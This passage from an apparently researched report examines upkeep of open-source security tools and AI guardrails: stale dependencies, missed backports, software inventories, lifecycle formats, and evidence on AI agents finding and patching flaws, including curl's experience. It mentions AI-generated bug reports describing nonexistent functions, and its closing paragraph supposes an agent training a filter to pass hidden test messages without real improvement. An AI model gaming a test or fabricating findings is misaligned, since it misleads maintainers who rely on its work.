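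Black Duck found that only 7 per cent of individual components were the latest version, and 41 per cent were ten or more versions behind. In the sector that includes AI and machine learning, 6 per cent were the latest version, compared with 18 per cent in aerospace and transport. Black Duck suggests that safety-critical industries do better mainly because they add fewer components.

Many releases only add features, so running an old version is not always dangerous, but some old versions have flaws that their developers fixed long ago. Four vulnerabilities in jQuery, a library for building web pages, each appeared in at least a quarter of the codebases years after patches became available. The jQuery developers had already released the fixes, so a shortage of maintainers does not explain why the flaws remained.

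Companies put off updates for understandable reasons. A new version may change how a function works, so developers have to rewrite their own code, or it may conflict with another component that needs the old version. Every update also needs testing, which takes time away from building features. Black Duck points out that skipping one update makes the next one harder. If the bank has fallen five versions behind on its guardrail, it has to handle five sets of changes at once, probably in a hurry because of a security flaw.

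Companies seem to fix the worst problems. The share of codebases with a critical vulnerability fell from 48 to 44 per cent in a year, even though the average number of vulnerabilities per codebase more than doubled. Part of that increase came from a change in record-keeping, after Linux kernel developers began to assign official identifiers to far more of the flaws in their code.

Orca Security, which sells security scanning, gives a much starker figure for AI software, reporting that 99.9 per cent of vulnerabilities with an available fix remain unpatched. A figure so close to 100 is reason for caution. A scan of running systems finds the flaws that are still there and misses those already fixed, so if Orca counted this way, the figure would be a poor measure of how often companies install fixes.

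Installing every update immediately would also be risky. In September 2025, attackers took over maintainers' accounts and published infected versions of more than 500 JavaScript packages, according to Black Duck. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns that updating too soon can bring in malicious software, and reports that half of organisations use libraries within a day of their release. The bank would probably do best to wait a few days before installing routine updates and to hurry only when a release fixes a serious flaw.

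### Fixes that miss the released version

Even a bank that installs each release promptly can miss a fix, because developers write code in a development version, usually called the main branch, and publish releases from it only every few weeks or months. Many projects also maintain older versions for users who can't move to the newest one. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers keep a separate "stable branch" for each old version, add security patches to it and publish repaired versions at regular intervals.

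Backporting means copying a fix from the main branch to a released version. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, uses the term "backport gap" for cases in which developers fix a flaw on the main branch but forget to backport the fix. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), an interview with Josh Bressers, he explains that the latest release then stays vulnerable while the fix is visible in the project's public history. Attackers can read that history, and the description of the change often includes the number of the security notice.

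Suppose the maintainers of a guardrail released version 1.4 in June and fixed a flaw on the main branch in July, but have not yet released a version with the fix. A bank that uses the guardrail checks for updates every morning, as a careful user would, and finds that 1.4 is still the latest version. Its copy still has the flaw, and an attacker who reads the July change knows how to exploit it.

Nisimi found that maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting is largely manual, because only maintainers know which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on features. Some projects had set up a label to trigger an automatic backport, but either nobody applied it or it didn't work properly.

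By his own count, the gaps he has found number "in the thousands", though some may be harmless. If developers added the faulty code after the last release and then fixed it, the released version never had the flaw. The delay also varies. A project that publishes every two weeks closes the gap with its next release, but in one that is winding down, the fix may be among the last changes anyone makes and may never be released.

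### Inventories of what is installed

When a flaw becomes public, a company first has to find out whether it uses the affected component. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. A program can check the list against each new security notice and raise an alert when a notice covers a listed component. Without an SBOM, someone has to search every system for the component.

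The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make such inventories compulsory for manufacturers from December 2027. They must keep the list up to date and show it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. The Act requires the list to include only the components a product uses directly. Black Duck found that 64 per cent of open-source components in a typical codebase are dependencies of other dependencies, so a manufacturer could meet the minimum and leave out most of its components. The xz library reached the remote-login program as an indirect dependency.

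Inventories are starting to cover AI models as well. Black Duck reports that 49 per cent of the organisations it studied include open-source models in the software they ship. Models are easy to overlook because developers can store them among a program's other files without declaring them, or retrain them until they no longer match the original.

A name and version are not enough to identify a model, since most model names have no version and the weights can change while the name stays the same. A useful entry would include a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if any weight does. Ajibode and colleagues used hashes to detect altered weights. The entry should also list the base model, so that when its developer announces a fault, the bank can find every filter that might share it.

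Fewer than half of the organisations Black Duck surveyed rated themselves highly effective at tracking open-source dependencies. An inventory of these dependencies works only if somebody publishes a notice, and nobody does when a filter falls behind new attacks.

### Machine-readable end dates

An SBOM lists what a company has installed but doesn't show whether anyone still supports it. That information is often in a blog post or a note on the project page, if it exists at all. OASIS, a standards organisation, is developing OpenEoX, a machine-readable format for publishing this information. The format is meant for hardware and software from both commercial vendors and open-source maintainers.

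Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, list the four dates it covers:

- general availability, when the product first comes out
- end of sales, the last day on which the vendor sells it
- end of security support, after which there are no more security patches
- end of life, when all support stops

A vendor would publish these dates for each product. The bank's software would look up every item in its inventory and might warn that the guardrail will stop getting security patches in six months. The bank could then test a replacement while the old filter still had support.

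A volunteer may not want to write a full support policy. Harband and Roguski, who work on two different standards, recommend a lighter format called Common Lifecycle Enumeration, or CLE, for individual maintainers. A maintainer can use a CLE record to announce a single event, such as the end of support for one version or a change of project name. The groups behind the two standards are working together so that a record in one can refer to a record in the other.

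CLE is further along than OpenEoX. Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration Specification* (2025) reached version 1.0 in December 2025. OpenEoX has attracted larger backers, including Cisco, Microsoft, IBM and Red Hat, who supported a white paper that OASIS (2025) published in April 2025. Its committee approved a draft of the core format in May 2025 but was still preparing its first formal draft for publication in April 2026, when its secretary proposed the submission in *Motion for #176*. Even after a format is published, vendors have to fill in the dates and companies need tools that read them.

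Such a lifecycle record could have helped the many people who kept using LLM Guard after its last release, by alerting those responsible for the automated systems that kept reinstalling it. But Protect AI would have had to publish the record, and it might not have done so, since it left an outdated description on the package's page for a year.

Volunteers who gradually stop contributing are even less likely to announce an end date, since many expect to come back. For those projects, a program can only estimate when support ended from signs such as the last commit, which is error-prone. Even a supported guardrail can be badly out of date. A bank choosing a filter would need to know when developers last trained it on new attacks, which is not among the four OpenEoX dates.

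## Whether AI tools relieve maintainers or add to their work

Much of the upkeep that volunteers put off is repetitive, such as updating dependencies, copying fixes into older releases and retraining a filter on new examples. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, can now do some of this work. They can also search public code for flaws and send everything they find to maintainers, who then have more to check.

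### Two forecasts

Optimists expect agents to take over the maintenance work nobody wants. Unlike human maintainers, agents don't lose interest, graduate or change jobs, and they can work on code that no human has opened for two years. Google's CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, including some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines. If agents were cheap and dependable, a bank that relied on an unmaintained guardrail could fork the code and have an agent adapt it to each new version of Python or PyTorch.

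Pessimists expect agents to find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells software security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, before any fixes. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar argument from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery. They accept that AI-written code may improve, but argue that a person still has to assess the extra volume.

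Both forecasts could come true at once, since a project with plenty of good fixes could still lack people to approve them.

### What agents can do without help

The most thorough test of these forecasts is a review in *SoK* by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (November 2026), who work at the US standards institute NIST and two universities. They rate AI systems separately on finding flaws, confirming that flaws are real, writing patches and checking patches. They modeled the structure of their autonomy scale on the levels used for self-driving cars.

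| Level | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who takes every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods |

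A second scale, for correctness, measures how many of a system's results are right. At C0 most are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1 most are right. At C2 they are right about as often as an expert's, which usually means nine times in ten. C3 is the same standard on code that experts and automated tests have already examined for years.

By November 2026, agents could find and confirm flaws in real software without help and about as reliably as experts (A4 and C2), even when they ran on open-weights models. Only systems restricted to selected partners had reached that standard for writing patches. Patches from publicly available systems were mostly right (C1), so each one still needed checking.

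An agent with a high autonomy level may not save anyone time. Under the definitions, checking its results afterwards does not lower the level, so an A4 agent can still leave a maintainer with days of work.

AI agents also did most of the collecting and scoring for the review, and two of the researchers then checked every entry. At first, the researchers agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in 10 of 16 cases. They clarified the scoring rules and had the agents score everything again, after which they agreed on 15 of 16. The second result slightly overstates how reliable the agents are, because the researchers based the clarifications on the earlier disagreements.

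### What changed in the public records

The review's measurements of public records don't depend on those ratings. Their main source is the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. It gained 39,638 records between January and October 2025, and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in the four months from July 2026. Among flaws whose code researchers could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared six to eleven times as often as the year before.

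Only 2,290 of the 2026 records, or about 2.6 per cent, name an AI system as the finder. The true share must be higher, because most records don't name a tool. Lbath and colleagues leave open how much of the increase AI caused. Companies and projects seem to have used the new tools mainly on their own code, since the records they issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from outside bodies such as bounty programmes.

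Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in how long repairs take, even though there were more than twice as many flaws to deal with. They examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software vendors and gives them 120 days to publish a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

Google became somewhat faster at fixing flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser. The median time to fix one was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer, or the flaws may have been easier to fix.

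Attacks did not come noticeably sooner either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those it listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed the extra work without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways the catalogue records.

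The steady repair times offer limited reassurance, because the medians include only flaws that somebody fixed. None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative notices credits an AI system, and vendors in that programme work to a deadline. The figures therefore show that vendors with a deadline have kept up, but they provide little evidence about volunteers. The latest median was 148 days, the highest in the series, though it covers only 28 fixes in six weeks.

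### Reports that arrive in bulk

To find out how many reported flaws get fixed at all, Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send reports in different ways.

| Programme | How reports reach the people who can fix the code | Reports | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz | Automated tests built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero | Selected reports from Google researchers | 376 | 93% |
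| Big Sleep | Selected reports from a Google AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports from an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | Bulk reports from automated tests of Linux | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk reports from a security company's AI programme | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Bulk reports that an outside firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic | Bulk reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
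| XBOW | Bulk reports from an AI agent to bounty programmes | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94 per cent of the selected reports but only 5 to 26 per cent of those sent in bulk. The problem existed before AI-based searching. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot were already running automated tests that produced thousands of reports, and projects fixed most of what OSS-Fuzz found and about a quarter of what syzbot found.

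These comparisons don't prove that sending reports in bulk prevents repairs. The programmes differ in the software they examine and in how serious and how old their findings are. Some of the AI programmes' reports were probably also too recent to have led to a fix by the time of the count. When an ordinary repair takes about 100 days, a report sent in October is unlikely to appear as fixed in early November. Anthropic's 5 per cent could rise considerably with time alone.

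The table casts doubt on the idea that making flaws easier to find is enough to make open-source code safer. Three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate because the people who received the findings were paid to repair that code. An outside volunteer who receives the same list gets no extra time to make the repairs.

### Why so little is known about AI patches

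Agents that wrote good patches could close this gap, but the evidence is weakest for writing and checking patches. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent parties have confirmed the best results for finding flaws. The best results for patching come from reports with details that others can check, and those for checking patches come mostly from the systems' developers.

It is easier to prove that a flaw exists than to prove that a patch fixes it. An agent can show that a flaw is real by making the program crash, but a patch can pass every test and still leave the cause in place or break something else. Human patches have this problem too. In one older study, about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

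Another reason is that many developers publish how many of their patches projects accepted, but not how many they proposed. CodeMender's 72 accepted fixes would be impressive if it had proposed 80, but much less so if it had proposed 2,000. OpenAI does give a rollback rate for its Defense Factory, which repairs code for selected partners. Only 0.53 per cent of its fixes, or about one in 190, were rolled back. That is a good sign, but a fix that left part of a flaw in place might never be rolled back, because nobody would notice.

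The best independent evidence concerns a narrow task, backporting fixes to released versions. PortGPT is an open-source agent that does this, and Linux maintainers merged every backport its developers submitted. Small teams often forget to backport fixes, so an agent that did it well would remove a source of unfixed flaws.

In Patch the Planet, maintainers merged 69 per cent of the patches the programme offered but had fixed only 24 per cent of all the flaws it reported. Maintainers may be much more likely to fix a flaw when the report includes a patch, but the programme may also have written patches mainly for projects that were already responding.

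### How curl went from too many false reports to too many good ones

The experience of curl, which runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, shows what these numbers mean for maintainers. Stenberg used to offer money to people who found vulnerabilities in it, as a reward for long hours of searching. Generative AI let people seek that reward with far less effort. One report that Stenberg dissects described a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Only about 5 per cent of the reports curl received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities.

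Stenberg ended the payments at the start of February 2026. The project also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, found that this was a mistake and moved them back on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

The invented reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 11 April 2026 lists seven new reports in a week, one of which the project confirmed as a vulnerability. Reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged speculative reports, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to know which did more to reduce the invented ones.

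Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a technically correct report may take hours or days to assess, because someone has to understand the problem and decide whether an attacker could exploit it or it is just an ordinary bug. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick.

In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. They took holidays and went back to upkeep that the reports had been displacing, such as reviewing proposed features and improving documentation. They had no emergencies that month, and no worried company bought a support contract. Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited from the pause, but thought it unlikely.

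In late October, curl joined a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for flaws. The first email, on 5 November, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on the 45:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was the wrong way round, and the suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about.

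Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but the maintainer confirmed only 11 per cent as vulnerabilities, the measure of discovery that Lbath and colleagues use. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6 per cent of 1,752 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two confirmation rates cover different software and perhaps different models, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Still, a security firm and a maintainer can reasonably judge the same report differently, because the firm checks whether the flaw exists, while the maintainer also considers whether it could ever hurt a user.

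Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results. He was considering no longer using the service if the findings stayed so trivial. He still rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because a real flaw endangers users no matter who found it.

### A pilot that checked the findings first

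GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran a pilot to test whether more checking before a report goes out would help maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The projects were Caddy, Express, ImageMagick, Netty, and two that are software for building AI agents, AutoGPT and FastMCP.

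The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers. The manual checking took about two days per project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. That is more than twice the rate of any bulk programme in the table above that uses AI, even though some flaws may have been reported only recently. But only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release, so people who installed the latest version were still exposed to most of the flaws.

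An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour before any repair can begin. A Netty maintainer said that the hard part was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. The Netty maintainer's view seems to contradict that of Stenberg, who finds assessment slow and fixing quick. They probably differ because the pilot had already done much of the assessment for Netty, while curl's team had to do it alone.

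The pilot had no comparison group that received the raw findings, and Microsoft had a product to promote, since it announced a new security model at the same time. All six projects also came from a group that GitHub already funds. An unfunded project with one volunteer would probably have fixed fewer findings.

### What developers report in surveys

Two Linux Foundation surveys from 2026 cover a wider range of projects. Red Hat paid for one of them, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, which is based on responses from 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those who used AI said it roughly halved their time writing code and cut their time reviewing it by more than 40 per cent. About one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

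*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers estimated a quarter of the changes proposed to their projects were "AI slop". Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors put the share close to a third, and burnout had become their main worry about AI-assisted work. Maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality. Three in four maintainers used AI themselves to help vet proposed changes.

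These figures are people's own estimates, and developers can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Even if the figures are right, faster reviewing may not keep up with the growth in submissions. A maintainer who needs 40 per cent less time for each review can handle about two-thirds more submissions in the same hours, but curl's security reports had already more than doubled by April.

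The other survey, reported in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), asked 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of these, 83 per cent were concerned about the work caused by frequent component updates, while 44 per cent felt prepared for it. Sixty per cent said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages their software depends on, and 16 per cent said the opposite. AI can therefore add to maintenance even when it generates no reports for maintainers to handle, because every extra package will need updates for years.

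Having someone responsible for the work seemed to help. Among teams with a dedicated person or group for AI threats, 43 per cent fixed most new alerts immediately, compared with 23 per cent of other teams, though those teams with a dedicated role may simply have had more money. The article's author runs ActiveState, which helped pay for the survey and benefits when customers worry about keeping components up to date.

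### Whether secrecy still protects users

Security researchers traditionally report a flaw in private and give the maintainer a fixed period, often 90 days, to publish a fix. This protects users as long as nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. According to one estimate from before AI-based searching, other people found only 5.7 per cent of secretly held vulnerabilities each year.

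In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues that maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because the researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. He thinks this arrangement has lost most of its value because a maintainer can now get much the same findings from a language model, and so can an attacker. The scarce work is now checking which findings are real, and a stranger's report doesn't reduce that work because the maintainer has no reason to trust the stranger's checking.

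The evidence on checking mostly supports him. The high repair rates for Big Sleep and the GitHub pilot also fit his argument, because he makes an exception for researchers maintainers already trust.

There is also some evidence that keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as public. Hiding a flaw until the fix is ready also gives users little time to install the fix, since AI models have, in demonstrations, built working attacks from published fixes within hours.

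But Valsorda's first point weakens his second. If attackers also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms, they can learn which flaws are real from public reports that a maintainer has confirmed. Keeping serious flaws secret would then still be useful, at least for the days it takes to prepare a release.

As a compromise, the curl project has since 26 October 2026 asked people to report minor and moderate flaws publicly, where anyone can help assess them, and only serious ones privately. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws, but says the team could not cope otherwise. Earlier that month, curl brought its next release forward to fix a serious flaw and kept the details secret until it came out. Most projects have not followed curl's example. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*,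 reports that more projects are opening private channels and that researchers are using them at record scale.

### How much of this applies to small safety tools

Results from Chrome and curl apply only in part to the many guardrails and test tools that one or two volunteers maintain. Chrome has Google's engineers, and curl has a full-time lead developer.

The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. If the developer of the bank's filter got 45 reports like curl's and needed 30 to 60 minutes to understand each, reading them would take 23 to 45 hours, or about one to two years for a volunteer with two hours a month to spare.

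That is probably a worst case, because a scan of a small filter would produce a much shorter list. For most small tools, the greater danger is that nobody reads the report. An agent could send a perfect patch to each of the inactive robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues found, and nobody would merge it. A bank could still apply the patch to its own fork.

How much agents can help also depends on the job. Updating dependencies is the easiest job to hand over, and it can be automated without language models. In a 2021 study, projects accepted 65 per cent of the security updates that an automated tool proposed, and only 3 per cent broke the build. An agent can also take just minutes to write the code that moves a filter to a new model, but somebody still has to retest the filter.

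The review by Lbath and colleagues doesn't cover the most important work in maintaining a guardrail, which is keeping up with new attacks and new kinds of harm. A filter that misses requests for gambling advice, for example, has no CVE record. The best evidence on this work comes from Sangfor, and it supports the optimistic view, because automating most of each update saved its staff a great deal of time. But Sangfor still relied on people to confirm every threat and on customers to report many of them.

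A volunteer could get some of the same benefit by building a good set of test messages before letting an agent change the filter. The volunteer could then check each new version in a few minutes. The volunteer would have to hide the messages from the agent, which might otherwise train the filter to pass the test without making it better at catching new attacks.
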